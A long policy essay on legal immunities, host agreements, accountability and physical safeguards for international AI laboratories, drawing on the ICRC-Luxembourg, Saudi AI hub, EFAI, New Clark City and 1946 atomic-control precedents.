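Luxembourg gave the equipment needed to run the ICRC's data centre immunity from every form of legal process, even if the ICRC only rents it. An AI laboratory would want the same protection, but this would make its chips harder to finance. AI companies often rent their chips or borrow against them, and a lender expects to repossess the hardware if the payments stop. If the courts can't order that, the lender will charge more or refuse to lend, and the member states will have to pay for the chips in advance.

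The World Bank also depends on borrowing, and its founding articles let creditors sue it in national courts where it has an office but bar anyone from seizing its assets before a final judgment. An AI laboratory could accept similar terms for its chips and keep absolute immunity for its model weights, so a creditor who won in court would receive wiped chips.

Lawyers disagree about what counts as an organisation's "property and assets", so it is unclear whether the phrase covers model weights. The scholars August Reinisch and Gian Luca Burci take it to mean things of economic value that local law allows someone to own, including intellectual property. Weights may not qualify on this view, because many legal systems don't treat data as something a person can own, and it is unclear whether copyright protects weights. Raab-Gray and Marelli prefer to ask who controls the asset. On their reading,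 weights could be both archives and assets, so they could still be protected if a court rejected one of the two labels. The drafters could remove the doubt by listing weights under both headings.

Immunity from lawsuits is a separate promise, and its scope depends on which document grants it. In 2019 the US Supreme Court held that an organisation relying on the 1945 act has only the immunity that foreign governments have in American courts, which doesn't cover their commercial activity. A laboratory in the United States that sold access to its models could therefore face lawsuits over those sales, unless a treaty gave it broader immunity, as one does for the UN.

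The guarantee also needs a separate clause on the host's legislation. Luxembourg accepts that the ICRC follows its own rules on personal data instead of the EU's, and that firms processing data for the ICRC answer to the ICRC's rules for that work. It also treats transfers of personal data as lawful when the ICRC's humanitarian work requires them. If an AI laboratory had the same terms, European companies could send it personal data for training, and people who objected would have to complain to the laboratory. The laboratory's members could decline the exemption, or write the host's AI and privacy laws into the laboratory's own rules and have an independent body enforce them.

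The treaty should also state that immunity from seizure continues during war, as the charter of the Bank for International Settlements in Basel does, because war would be the worst time for an AI laboratory. Drafters tend to think of lawsuits and tax disputes instead.

### Staff, visas and contractors

Immunity for staff is easier to arrange than entry to the country, because the functional immunity that UN officials have would suit most researchers. Under the UN's 1947 headquarters agreement, American authorities may not obstruct the travel of officials and delegates to the New York site, and must issue any visas they need free of charge and as quickly as possible. A laboratory would want the same for its researchers, visiting scientists and their families, since few people will move to a country where their spouse can't live or work. It would also need the clause discussed earlier, under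 which sharing technology among staff of any nationality doesn't count as an export.

The founding treaty should also bar member states from forbidding their citizens to work at the laboratory, because a promise by the host could not prevent this.

Outside contractors do much of the work in a modern data centre. Engineers from the chip supplier repair the machines, and software firms run the systems on them. A prosecutor who couldn't search the laboratory might question one of these engineers instead. Under the ICRC's agreement with Luxembourg, anyone who provides services under contract, including employees of a service company, is an "expert", and Luxembourg can't require experts to disclose what they learn in that work. The protection covers only disclosure, so it doesn't help an engineer who steals a server or drives drunk, and the ICRC can waive it.

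An AI laboratory should copy this almost word for word and extend it to courts outside the host state. Luxembourg's courts can't force an ICRC contractor to talk, but the contractor's home state still can. The treaty could require every member state to give contractors the same protection in its own courts, which would help so long as the main suppliers came from member states.

### Power, networks and guards

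The Luxembourg agreement focuses on data, and a humanitarian organisation's servers use little electricity. An AI site has to negotiate for power in a way that few international organisations have needed to. The UN's headquarters agreement is a starting point. In it, the American authorities agreed to use their powers to keep the site supplied with services such as electricity and water and, if those services were interrupted, to treat the UN's needs as equal to those of essential US government agencies.

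That promise was easy to make for an office complex. A large AI data centre can use as much electricity as a city, and in a winter shortage any government would heat people's homes before it powered the chips, so it would break a treaty that required otherwise. The laboratory could accept cuts in a genuine shortage on the same terms as other large industrial users, and the host could promise never to cut the supply to put pressure on it. A few days of backup power would at least let the staff save their work and shut down safely. The network clause can be shorter, especially if the laboratory stays off the public internet, but the laboratory's links to its other data centres would need the protection from interception that Luxembourg gives the ICRC.

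Raab-Gray and Marelli explain that immunity matters only when someone begins legal proceedings, whereas inviolability applies at all times and also obliges the host to protect the site against others. Both Luxembourg agreements require the state to protect a data centre it provides to the same standard as its own. The ICRC gets no such promise for space it rents from a commercial firm, because Luxembourg might not be able to secure someone else's building to that standard.

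The security of the host's own data centres would be a low standard for a laboratory holding some of the world's most valuable model weights, because few governments build data centres to withstand a determined attack by a great power. The members would do better to write a specific standard into the agreement and split the cost of meeting it.

The host can't protect the laboratory from hackers without learning something about its traffic, a problem the ICRC struggled with. Luxembourg agreed to pass on what it knows about cyber attacks that affect the ICRC, including attacks aimed at someone else, but the agreement doesn't expressly require it to stop them. The parties left the procedure for exchanging sensitive information to a later agreement. Marelli has argued elsewhere that relying too much on the host would endanger the organisation's independence. An AI laboratory has the same problem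 with much more at stake, because the host's cyber defenders would be best placed to steal from it. The laboratory could have its own security staff watch the network inside the fence and give the host only the technical details of attacks.

### Waiver and disputes

Every immunity clause needs a rule on who can waive the immunity. At CERN and the UN, the head of the organisation decides. The director of an AI laboratory would come under heavy pressure from the host state and the largest shareholder, and a waiver that let police copy the model weights could not be undone. The council could reserve decisions on such waivers for itself and require a large majority, with the host state abstaining. The director could still waive immunity for ordinary matters, such as a traffic accident or an unpaid bill. The members might also waive immunity in advance for some claims, such as those from outsiders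 injured by a model, up to the limit of an insurance policy.

The guarantee would have to give the organisation a tribunal it can use in disputes with its host. CERN's convention lets member states take disagreements about its meaning to the International Court of Justice, but only states can be parties to cases there, so an organisation can't sue its host. Host agreements usually provide for arbitration instead. The arbitration clause should name an outsider who will appoint an arbitrator if the host refuses to, since otherwise the host can block the case by not appointing one.

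Arbitration often takes years, so no tribunal will be quick enough to prevent someone from copying the weights, which could take an afternoon. The treaty could instead name events that everyone can see, such as soldiers entering the site or the power going off without a declared shortage. Members might agree to stop chip deliveries and recall their citizens if one of these happened, without waiting for a ruling. That only works if the members are willing to act against the host, and a host that is a close ally of most of them might reasonably doubt that they would.

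### Notice, and the weights on exit

Most host agreements allow either side to leave. The World Health Organization's agreement with Egypt, which covered its regional office in Alexandria, let either party end it on two years' notice if talks on revising it failed. When Arab governments wanted to move the office after Egypt made peace with Israel, the International Court of Justice advised in 1980 that both the organisation and Egypt had to consult in good faith and allow a reasonable period for an orderly move. A country hosting an AI laboratory would therefore owe it some notice even under a badly drafted agreement.

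Two years' notice would be ample for an office. An AI laboratory could move its weights in hours and its people in months, but it might not be able to move its chips at all, because sending advanced American chips on to a new country can require a licence from Washington. A replacement site with enough electricity may take several years to build, so the notice period should probably be that long, and immunity should last until the final server has gone. Diplomatic law already has a rule of this kind. When two countries break off relations, or even go to war, the host must still respect and protect the embassy's premises, property and archives.

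The dissolution clause in CERN's convention could cause problems if an AI laboratory copied it. If CERN dissolves and its members don't agree otherwise, the state where it has its seat winds it up, and the members share any surplus in proportion to what they have paid. That is sensible for equipment such as magnets and furniture, but in an AI laboratory it would give the host state control of everything, including the model weights, when the organisation could no longer protect itself.

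The exit clause would have to say what happens to the weights when the laboratory moves, the organisation dissolves, or a member leaves. If the laboratory moves, the old host's copies should be erased in front of inspectors from other members, and the machines that held them destroyed if necessary. If the organisation dissolves, the members could delete the weights, which would destroy something that cost billions, or give every member a copy, which would spread a possibly dangerous model to countries with very different security. A state that leaves or is expelled could receive money instead of weights. The treaty should set the sum from the start, because the members will find it much harder to agree once someone is leaving.

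### Saudi Arabia's three hubs

Saudi Arabia has proposed a legal status for foreign data centres. Its communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law on 14 April 2025, for comment until 14 May, and the law would take effect sixty days after publication in the official gazette. Two law firms, Reed Smith and CMS, described the draft while the consultation was open, so a final law could differ from their descriptions. CMS's *Shaping the future of data sovereignty* (2025) notes that the draft mentions AI only in its title. The draft is about "advanced technologies" that foreign governments and companies would develop for peaceful purposes.

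It creates three kinds of hub, each of which can be a whole data centre or a clearly separate part of one.

| | Private hub | Extended hub | Virtual hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | A foreign government, the "guest country" | A private operator | A service provider incorporated in Saudi Arabia |
| What it holds | The guest country's data and systems, for its own use | The operator's data, applications and services | The data of the provider's customers |
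| Whose law applies | The guest country's | The guest country's | That of a designated foreign state, where the customers are based |
| What it needs | A treaty between the guest country and Saudi Arabia | Agreements between the Saudi authority and both the operator and the guest country | The Saudi authority's approval of the provider |
| Immunity | Similar to diplomatic immunity, within the terms of the treaty | Unclear | None |

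Of the three, the private hub is most like Estonia's data embassy and offers the firmest protection, but it would suit an international laboratory badly. The draft, as the two firms describe it, is written for one guest country with one set of laws. A group of states would therefore have to let one member act as the guest on behalf of the rest, or persuade Saudi Arabia to accept an international organisation in that role.

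AI companies are more likely to want an extended hub, and there the word "embassy" could mislead them. The hub replaces Saudi law with the guest country's law, so the operator is still bound by law. An American company with the United States as its guest country would still have to obey a letter like Lutnick's. Virtual hubs go further, because Saudi authorities would help to enforce any binding orders that courts in the designated foreign state issued about the customers' data. That would suit a German bank that wants to store its records under German law, but it would work against a laboratory hoping to escape every government's orders.

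The draft would also let Saudi Arabia's Council of Ministers, or someone it delegates, end any agreement made under the law "to protect the Kingdom's safety, national security, and sovereignty". This power would matter more to an AI laboratory than any of the privileges. According to CMS, the ministers could also end an agreement if the guest country no longer had diplomatic relations with Saudi Arabia. After a termination, the privileges would last for an agreed period or for up to 120 days, depending on the type of hub.

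This is a much larger exception than Luxembourg's, which lets officials enter a room during a fire but leaves the ICRC's rights intact. The Saudi ministers could end the rights altogether, and their reasons for doing so would become more persuasive as the laboratory became more important. A data centre full of foreign tax records will rarely threaten Saudi national security, but a model that can find serious flaws in computer systems might do so every day. The diplomatic ground would also work in the opposite way from the embassy rule, under which protection matters most after relations have broken down.

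A guest country could negotiate better terms. Under international law, Saudi Arabia would need a basis in the treaty or in the general law of treaties to end it early, whatever powers its ministers had under domestic law. A careful guest would refuse to copy the reservation into the treaty, or would limit it to defined events and require longer notice. Private operators would have less leverage. Even with a good treaty, 120 days would give a company plenty of time to delete its weights but very little to move a large cluster, so it would probably lose the use of its chips.

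### The European Future AI Initiative

The newest shared laboratory takes a different approach. On 2 December 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) with the European Commission. According to the French presidency's announcement, *L'Europe lance EFAI* (Élysée, 2026), the initiative combines public computing capacity with private investment to create a research laboratory.

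The plan has two legal bodies, according to Libnanews, a Lebanese news site. The states are preparing a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC), a type of joint body that EU law provides for digital projects. It would gather their computing capacity and be open to other countries. The European Commission's *Progress report on multi-country projects* (2025) lists an existing EDIC for language technologies. The laboratory itself would be a non-profit European company with the consortium as its shareholder. It would hire the researchers, choose the projects and share out the computing time. Neither body exists yet, and Super Express' *Powstanie europejskie laboratorium AI. Polska dołącza do technologicznej szarży*, a report in a Polish tabloid, also describes both as still in preparation. The laboratory should start work in the second quarter of 2027.

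The first phase is worth over €1 billion, much of it not in cash. Private partners, including the American chip maker AMD and the German group Schwarz Digits, have promised about €800 million over five years in money, computing time and engineering help. The seven governments are considering a further 100 million hours of computing on graphics processors each year for five years, which equals about 11,400 chips running day and night. That is roughly a ninth of what LAION wanted for its version of a CERN for AI. The planned research is mostly on simulation, new learning methods, models of the physical world and tools for scientists, although Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* presents the project as work on frontier models.

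The founders haven't announced any immunity for EFAI, where its seat will be, or which sites will supply its computing time. EFAI therefore has no special legal protection at present, and the two legal forms they have chosen wouldn't give it any automatically. If the laboratory uses the EU's standard form of European company, its registered office and head office will be in one member state, and much of that state's company law will apply to it. Local police could search it with a warrant, local courts could hear claims against it, and the government could requisition its property under whatever emergency powers it has.

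The laboratory would still have more protection than an ordinary company in an ordinary country. A member state that took it from its partners would probably break EU law, and the Commission could bring that state before the EU's Court of Justice, which can impose fines. The court is quicker than most arbitration, and its rulings are harder to ignore. But the EU treaties leave national security to each member state, so a host could raise much the same defence as the Saudi draft provides. The court would look closely at whether that defence was genuine. The founders also depend on AMD, which has to obey American export controls wherever the laboratory is.

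Whether any of this matters depends on what the laboratory keeps secret. The founders want open science, but they also expect to create companies from some of the results, and they haven't decided how to license the research, the models or the weights. A host has no reason to seize a model that anyone can download. If the laboratory reserved its best models for its new companies, a host would have a reason to seize them, and the other six governments could rely only on ordinary law.

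The EU could give EFAI more. The EU's own buildings are inviolable under a protocol to its treaties, and EU legislation extends that protocol to EuroHPC, the joint body that buys Europe's public supercomputers. Luxembourg, also a founder, has already written two agreements that protect other people's data on its soil. The seven governments would find it easiest to ask for similar terms before they choose a seat, while several of them still want to host it.

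## The case for keeping AI laboratories under national law

The founders of EFAI, the new European laboratory, have not announced any legal immunity for it, and some people would advise against seeking it. An ordinary laboratory answers to the local police, regulators and courts, whereas an immune one would answer mainly to a council of the states that own it. If AI is as dangerous as many supporters of an international laboratory believe, they are proposing to weaken legal oversight of an institution that badly needs it.

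### Guarding the laboratory

Jeremie and Edouard Harris interviewed former intelligence officers, special forces soldiers and data centre builders for *America's Superintelligence Project*. They describe an attack costing about $20,000 that could disable a $2 billion data centre for at least six months. They also think Chinese spies could get into the leading American companies, and that no company can fix this without government help. A state can vet staff against intelligence files, watch for foreign agents and punish an attacker.

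All of this would be harder for an international laboratory. Each member state would normally vet its own citizens, so the laboratory would be about as secure as its most careless member. NATO has this problem. Herman Simm, the Estonian official responsible for protecting NATO secrets in his country, sold them to Russia for years before an Estonian court convicted him in 2009.

Urenco is a closer parallel. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands set it up in the early 1970s to enrich uranium together. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who worked for a Dutch subcontractor, copied its centrifuge designs, went home in 1975 and built Pakistan's enrichment programme with them. His network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

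But Khan worked in Amsterdam under ordinary Dutch law, and Dutch security officers already suspected him when he left. A Dutch court convicted him in his absence in 1983, and an appeal court overturned the verdict on a procedural point. Secrets also leak from purely national projects. The Manhattan Project, which built the American atomic bomb under military guard, employed at least two American-born spies, Theodore Hall and David Greenglass, as well as Klaus Fuchs, who came with the British team.

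The host state could still catch thieves at an immune site, because the director could invite the police in. The founding treaty could also oblige every member to treat the theft of model weights as a serious crime and to extradite suspects, and officers on loan from several members could vet all the staff to one standard. These measures would give the site much of the protection a national laboratory has, but they would not deter a foreign government. A country that sabotaged an American government laboratory would have to expect American retaliation, whereas it might reasonably hope that a group of governments would still not have agreed on a response a month later. National control therefore seems better at deterring foreign governments, at least when the host is strong enough to frighten an attacker, though a small state such as Luxembourg would gain little from it.

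### Inspection and the power to stop

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can demand a developer's documents and test a powerful general-purpose model. If it finds a serious risk, it can order the developer to restrict or withdraw the model. Developers of the most powerful models must also report serious incidents. In the United States, the export order of June 2026 made Anthropic switch off two models almost immediately. A laboratory with legal immunity could refuse to comply with any such order, much as CERN follows its own data protection rules instead of the EU's.

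Immunity would take more legal protection away from the public if a laboratory sold access to its models than if it only did research, because the AI Act does not cover models that developers build and use solely for research. An ordinary laboratory in Paris could avoid much of the act by never releasing anything. This gap in national law is worrying because a model can be stolen or get out of control before its release.

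The best reply is that a treaty can let inspectors in. CERN's accelerators produce radiation, which would normally bring in French and Swiss inspectors. In 2010 CERN and its two host states signed an agreement under which the French and Swiss radiation safety authorities inspect its facilities together. CERN keeps its inviolability because it consented to these inspections in advance. An AI laboratory could give a similar right of entry to specialists from the host state and several other members, who could examine training logs and speak privately with staff.

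Inspectors would need the power to stop a training run or a release without the approval of the laboratory's council. Otherwise the states that paid for a model would also decide whether it was too dangerous to use. A government that owned a laboratory would have the same conflict of interest. The US Atomic Energy Commission, for example, both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress separated the two jobs in 1974.

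Inspectors of international sites and national regulators would both have difficulty judging whether a new AI model is safe, so this difficulty is a poor reason to prefer national regulators. A radiation inspector has an instrument and a legal dose limit, but there is no agreed test for the safety of an AI model, and many of the people best able to judge it work for AI companies.

### People without a court

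International organisations have sometimes harmed people and then relied on their immunity. In Haiti, for example, cholera broke out in October 2010 after sewage from a camp of Nepalese UN peacekeepers leaked into a tributary of the country's longest river. The epidemic killed nearly 10,000 people and made more than 800,000 ill. The UN's convention on immunities obliges it to provide some way of settling private claims, and the UN had promised a claims commission in its agreement with Haiti but never set one up. In 2011, lawyers filed claims for about 5,000 victims. The UN replied in 2013 that the claims were "not receivable" because considering them would mean reviewing political and policy matters.

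The victims sued in New York, arguing that the UN could not keep its immunity while it refused to settle claims. A judge dismissed the case in 2015, and an appeal court agreed in 2016 that the convention does not make immunity depend on settling claims. In December 2016 Ban Ki-moon, then secretary-general, apologised to Haitians for the UN's role and asked governments for $400 million to fight cholera and help the victims, but they gave only a small part of it.

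European courts have been less willing to leave people without a legal remedy. Richard Waite and Terry Kennedy were programmers whom a contractor had placed at the European Space Agency's operations centre in Darmstadt. When their work there ended, they argued in the German courts that they had become the agency's employees, but the courts refused to decide the claim because the agency had immunity. In *Waite and Kennedy v Germany* (1999), the European Court of Human Rights ruled against the two men, but only after finding that they had "reasonable alternative means" of protecting their rights, mainly because they could have gone to the agency's own appeals board. The judges added that states cannot escape their human rights duties by handing work to an international organisation and granting it immunity.

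Belgian courts later applied that test with the opposite result, letting a former employee sue the Western European Union, a defence organisation, because its internal appeals procedure was not independent enough. The UN still gets special treatment. In 2013 the European Court accepted its immunity from a claim by relatives of people whom Bosnian Serb forces had murdered at Srebrenica, a town under UN protection, although the relatives had no other way to pursue the UN.

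The US Supreme Court narrowed immunity under the 1945 act in *Jam v International Finance Corporation* (2019), ruling by seven votes to one for fishermen and farmers who lived near a coal-fired power station in Gujarat, in western India. They said the plant had damaged their water, air and fish stocks. The corporation, the World Bank's arm for financing private companies, had lent $450 million towards the plant, and its own ombudsman had criticised its supervision of the project.

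The villagers still lost, because a judge decided in 2020 that their complaint was essentially about events in India and so did not fit the exception for commercial activity in the United States. The higher courts left that decision standing.

An AI laboratory in most of Europe would therefore have to offer the people it harmed a reasonable alternative to the courts, or judges might refuse to recognise its immunity. A laboratory in the United States without a treaty of its own could be sued over its American business, but a Kenyan hospital that its model had damaged might lose for the same reason as the Indian villagers. In many other possible host states, no court has set either limit, so victims would have only the remedies the treaty gave them.

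National law does not guarantee a remedy either. The US government tested nuclear weapons above ground in Nevada in the 1950s and early 1960s, and many people living downwind later developed cancer. In 1984 a federal judge found the government negligent, but an appeal court overturned the judgment because Americans cannot sue their government over its policy choices. Unlike the Haitians, they had a legislature that could help them, and in 1990 Congress passed a law that offered many of them $50,000 each. States running a laboratory together would have no common legislature, so they would have to provide for victims in the treaty itself.

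### What the treaty could give them

The immunity would be functional, as its supporters can point out, meaning that it would cover only the laboratory's official work. That limit does little about the harms people most fear from AI, because training and releasing models would be official work, just as running a camp was for the peacekeepers.

A duty to waive immunity would do more if someone outside the laboratory decided when it applied. At the UN, the organisation's own head decides. The treaty could give that decision to independent judges and require a waiver unless the laboratory offered the victim a fair hearing elsewhere. The European test would then apply wherever the laboratory was.

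Arbitration is the most likely form of fair hearing, but someone injured by an AI model who has no contract with the laboratory has no arbitration clause to rely on. Many investment treaties solve this problem for foreign investors by offering arbitration in advance to any investor with a claim. The laboratory's treaty could make the same offer to anyone injured by the laboratory's models. The laboratory should also pay claimants' early legal costs, since few could afford arbitration themselves.

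Compulsory insurance would ensure that there was some money to collect. Under the main nuclear liability treaties, the operator of a power station must pay for an accident even if nobody proves fault, and must hold insurance or other funds up to a set amount. Insurers know little about AI losses and might refuse to cover a frontier laboratory, in which case its member states could guarantee the payments themselves. Under the space liability convention of 1972, if an organisation such as the European Space Agency fails to pay what it owes within six months, the injured state can claim from the organisation's members.

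A stranger with all of these rights would probably be better off than someone injured by an ordinary AI company, who may have to prove fault in a foreign court. The accountability objection is therefore a good reason to reject a badly drafted treaty, but not every treaty.

### Harm that nobody can repair

Arbitration and insurance compensate people only after they have been harmed, and can fall far short after very large accidents. The Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan had financial cover of ¥120 billion when it melted down in 2011. By 2016 the Japanese government estimated the total cost at ¥21.5 trillion, about 180 times as much. If an AI model helped someone start a pandemic, or escaped human control, the cost could be far larger, and compensation could do little to repair the harm. The prospect of paying might make the members more careful, but states racing a rival often accept large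 risks.

A duty to waive immunity is only a little better here. The threat of prison might make a director more cautious, but not one who sincerely believed the model was safe.

Inspection is the only one of the usual replies that can prevent irreversible harm, and annual visits would not be enough, because a laboratory can train and copy a dangerous model between them. Inspectors would have to work on site all year, and staff would have to be free to approach them despite secrecy rules. The inspectors' orders to stop would have to take effect immediately. Stopping a safe training run by mistake wastes money and a few weeks, which seems acceptable. Under the treaty, an order could expire after two weeks unless a panel of outside experts confirmed it, to keep one member from using the inspectors to hold back the others.

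National regulators would still have one advantage over international inspectors, because they can send the police to enforce an order that a company ignores. The host country's police would have no right to enter an immune laboratory. The treaty could solve this by counting an inspectors' order as the laboratory's consent to entry, so that the police could lawfully come in whenever the inspectors asked. Neither this rule nor national law would work if the host's government wanted the dangerous work to continue.

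### Public ownership

Some opponents of private AI companies want citizens to control AI through their own governments. The American journalist Spencer Ackerman argued for public ownership in October 2026. The basic argument is that a few executives should not decide how to use a technology that could reorder the economy, and that voters can at least remove a government.

Free-market groups such as the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, oppose nationalisation. One common objection is that it would put the most powerful AI under the same leader as the army and the police. It would also bring back the conflict of interest that Congress tried to end at the Atomic Energy Commission. Buying the companies would be very expensive, because the US constitution requires the government to pay a fair price for property it takes.

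Even if nationalisation worked perfectly for Americans, people in Nairobi or Warsaw would have no vote and would depend on Washington as much as they do now. An international council would represent more of the people affected, but only weakly, through officials their ministers had appointed. National parliaments could get closer control by approving the laboratory's budget and instructing their delegates before big decisions. Similarly, Danish ministers need a parliamentary committee's backing for their position before major EU votes. Parliaments would find this harder with a laboratory whose most important decisions concerned secret models.

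### New Clark City

People in the Philippines have argued publicly since April 2026 over embassy-style protection for AI. That month the country joined Pax Silica, a group led by the United States that wants supply chains for minerals, chips and AI to depend less on China. The Philippine government set aside about 1,620 hectares (4,000 acres) for an industrial hub in New Clark City, a government development on former American military land about 100 kilometres north of Manila.

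The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the hub would have protections like an American embassy's and would operate under US common law, with a two-year lease renewable for 99 years. According to *The Indian Express*, this would have been the first such arrangement in the world. In an interview on 14 May, Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, said that the United States would take the land into its "custody" and treat it much like diplomatic premises. Hiyaw's *Group denounces Marcos' 'gift' of 4k acres to US' Pax Silica scheme* describes his plan as temporary diplomatic status, followed by two years of talks on taxes and long-term protection for investors.

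Philippine officials rejected the request when Helberg visited the site on 18 May. "That's their request, but we did not agree to that," said Joshua Bingcang, who runs the Bases Conversion and Development Authority (BCDA), the state agency that manages the land.

Helberg's main reason was that factories last longer than governments. He said in The Next Web's *The US is building a 4,000-acre AI hub in the Philippines* that investors spending billions need investments that "outlive administrations in both of our countries". Philippine presidents serve a single six-year term, and their successors have sometimes reversed investment deals. The worry is reasonable, but embassy status is an odd remedy. Immunity from seizure would protect a factory from a hostile successor, but exempting American staff from Philippine criminal law would not. Investors more often ask for arbitration abroad.

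Bingcang's reasons were mostly legal. His agency can offer only what Philippine statutes allow, and in Manila Bulletin's *US wants American law to govern new Philippine AI hub* (2026) he warned that offering more could get the whole project scrapped. He said the hub would be an ordinary business development contract. The Global Filipino Magazine's *PH rejects US bid for diplomatic immunity* adds that the justice department had already approved the legal framework. The 1987 constitution is a further difficulty, because it allows foreign military bases, troops and facilities only under a treaty that the Senate has accepted. The government could answer that the hub is purely economic, but Newswav's *Legal and sovereignty questions* notes that this would depend on what the hub contained.

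History also made the request hard to grant. The US military once operated from Clark, and Smith (2026) recalls in *Trump Left Manila Without a Pax Silica Deal* that Philippine senators voted in 1991 against letting American bases stay. Arnold Padilla of the International League of Peoples' Struggles, an activist group, listed what the state could lose under diplomatic custody, including police access, taxes, labour inspections, environmental regulation and the authority of its courts. The largest business group agreed with the refusal, though it wanted the hub built quickly. The Manila Bulletin editorial *High price of certainty in New Clark City* (2026) also backed the refusal, but took the American demand as a sign of how much the Philippines still has to do to attract the best technology companies.

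The two governments have given conflicting accounts of whether the United States requested immunity and whether it dropped the request. On his visit, Helberg said that the request would stay open during the two years of talks. Four days later Bingcang said that the Americans had dropped it, according to Manila Bulletin's *PCCI backs rejection of US immunity* (2026). Helberg has since called reports of any such request "patently untrue", according to Heydarian's *Philippines' bet on shaky investment pledges from the US risks China's ire*, which is hard to reconcile with Helberg's interview of 14 May. In August, Munoz's *Operationalizing Pax Silica as the Economic Anchor of the US-Philippine Alliance* (2026) listed the hub as having "agreed to operate without extraterritoriality and diplomatic immunity".

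In July the Philippines and the United States were exchanging drafts of an agreement on the hub and hoped to sign it in November, Bingcang said in BusinessWorld's *PHL, US finalize draft for Pax Silica AI hub framework* (2026). President Trump visited Manila in November but left without an agreement. Smith cites Human Rights Watch's count of at least 245 arrests around the protests. On 20 November the Philippine president, Ferdinand Marcos Jr., said "there is no deal yet" and promised that the site would have no data centres, according to Daily Tribune's *Marcos stands firm on Pax Silica amid protests over Tarlac AI hub* (2026).

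The same day, the Philippine ambassador in Washington, Jose Manuel Romualdez, said that the hub would need a law from Congress, with public hearings. The Daily Tribune's *Pax Silica hub to go through Congress* (2026) quotes him welcoming the debate this would bring. This was a change of course, since by Munoz's account Bingcang had kept the hub within existing law partly so that Congress would not have to act.

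The BCDA now counts 198 affected families living on the land, down from an earlier figure of nearly 400. Some belong to the Aeta, an indigenous people who have been seeking recognition of their ancestral land there since 1994. On 24 November the agency promised not to move anyone until it had secured the money and respected residents' rights. It had no estimate of the compensation and expected the incoming companies to pay. *BCDA commits to no Pax Silica evictions until funds, rights secured* (2026) reports that Senator Imee Marcos asked who would fight for the residents if only a commercial entity came in. Under embassy-style protection, a Philippine court could have ruled for the families but been unable to send officers onto the site to enforce the ruling.

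The New Clark City proposal differs from an international AI laboratory. A powerful foreign government wanted protection for its own companies' factories in a country it had once ruled, and the Philippines would have had no vote in running the zone. A state hosting an international laboratory would have a vote if it belonged to the organisation that ran it. Still, Philippine officials refused to give up jurisdiction in exchange for a promised ₱180 billion a year in revenue, at most, and nearly 200,000 jobs. A laboratory would employ far fewer people, so it would need to offer a host something else.

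The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, published an argument that Manila could keep its position on jurisdiction and bargain hard for technology, training and local hiring. Philippine business leaders have similar demands. Interaksyon's *Business group backs Pax Silica, calls for sovereignty protections* reports that one association wants Philippine laws, taxes and courts to apply throughout the site, and an independent body to check whether investors keep their commitments.

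Trade officials were still aiming for a framework by the end of 2026. On 1 December, Helberg said that the two governments wanted an outcome that "treats Filipino law as sacrosanct" and gives investors predictability, but he named no rules and no date (Daily Tribune, *Philippines holds final say on Clark AI hub as talks continue*, 2026). If Congress passes a law for the hub, a later Congress can repeal it, so investors will still face the risk that Helberg wanted to remove.

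## The case for physical and financial safeguards instead of legal promises

A treaty protects a laboratory only while the host government chooses to obey it. Some people would therefore put less effort into the treaty's wording and more into ensuring that a government that seized the laboratory would gain little or lose a great deal. They would spread the machines over several countries, lock the models so that no country could open them alone, or sell so many shares abroad that a seizure would make powerful enemies. American officials worked out a detailed plan of this kind for atomic energy in 1946.

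### Spreading the atomic plants

In January 1946 the US secretary of state, James Byrnes, set up a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to work out how the world might control atomic energy. The committee passed the question to five consultants led by David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government electricity agency. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer did most of the writing. Their *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), better known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report, appeared in March.

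The consultants did not believe that a treaty banning the bomb would hold, or that inspectors could enforce one while each country ran its own plants. They proposed an Atomic Development Authority, under the United Nations, that would own every uranium mine, every enrichment plant and every reactor able to make bomb material in quantity. Countries could still run small research reactors and do other work that seemed safe. Cheating would be easier to spot because any mine or enrichment plant the authority did not own would be illegal, whatever its stated purpose.

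The Authority's plants would have to be in some country's territory, and the consultants acknowledged that UN soldiers guarding them would be "little more than a token" against that country's army. They proposed instead that the Authority's charter spread the plants and stockpiles among countries, so that if one government seized those on its territory, the others could take over similar ones on theirs. The seizure would then put no other country at a disadvantage, and it would warn them all that the government was preparing for war.

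This works only if the other countries have time to react. The consultants wanted to keep stockpiles small and to "denature" them by mixing in material that made them useless for bombs until someone removed it. They estimated that a country that diverted the fuel from one denatured power reactor might need two or three years to make a few weapons. Bernard Baruch, who presented the American plan to the UN, thought a country that seized one of the Authority's production plants might have a bomb in 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

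There would be no such delay with model weights. A government that took a complete copy could run it the same day on any suitable chips, so its partners would need their own copies and chips ready in advance. If every member held a full copy, a seizure would give nobody a lead, but each copy would be another target for thieves. Splitting the weights among the members would avoid that problem, but if one government still got the whole model, its partners would have nothing to run.

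Some of the technical assumptions behind the 1946 plan were wrong. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) note that the denaturing the plan's consultants had in mind is not technically possible. According to Summerscales (2026), in *The Race to Nonproliferation*, by the 1950s uranium had also turned out to be much more common than people had thought, which made it impractical for one body to own all the mines. Relying on a technical lock for AI carries a similar risk.

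### Baruch's changes, and the failure

President Truman chose Baruch, a financier, to represent the United States, and Baruch thought the plan needed punishments. His speech of 14 June, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), listed the seizure of an Authority plant among five offences that should carry penalties fixed in advance. He also demanded that no great power be able to use its Security Council veto to protect an offender. He kept the proposal to spread the plants around the world.

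According to the US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, Baruch's one major change was to add enforcement, which the consultants had deliberately left out to avoid suggesting that they mistrusted the Soviet Union. Zaidi and Dafoe count two more: Baruch left more of the mining and refining to private companies, and he wanted a survey of Soviet uranium before the United States gave anything up.

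Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, found two faults with Baruch's plan. He argued that the veto hardly mattered, because once a country had broken the treaty the others could respond as they liked, even by going to war, whatever the Security Council decided. He also thought the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with, the secrecy of its research and of its uranium. Baruch wanted it to give up both at once, while the Americans kept their bombs. Wallace's first point still counts against plans that rely on punishment, since a vote to punish a powerful host adds little to what its partners are already able and willing to do.

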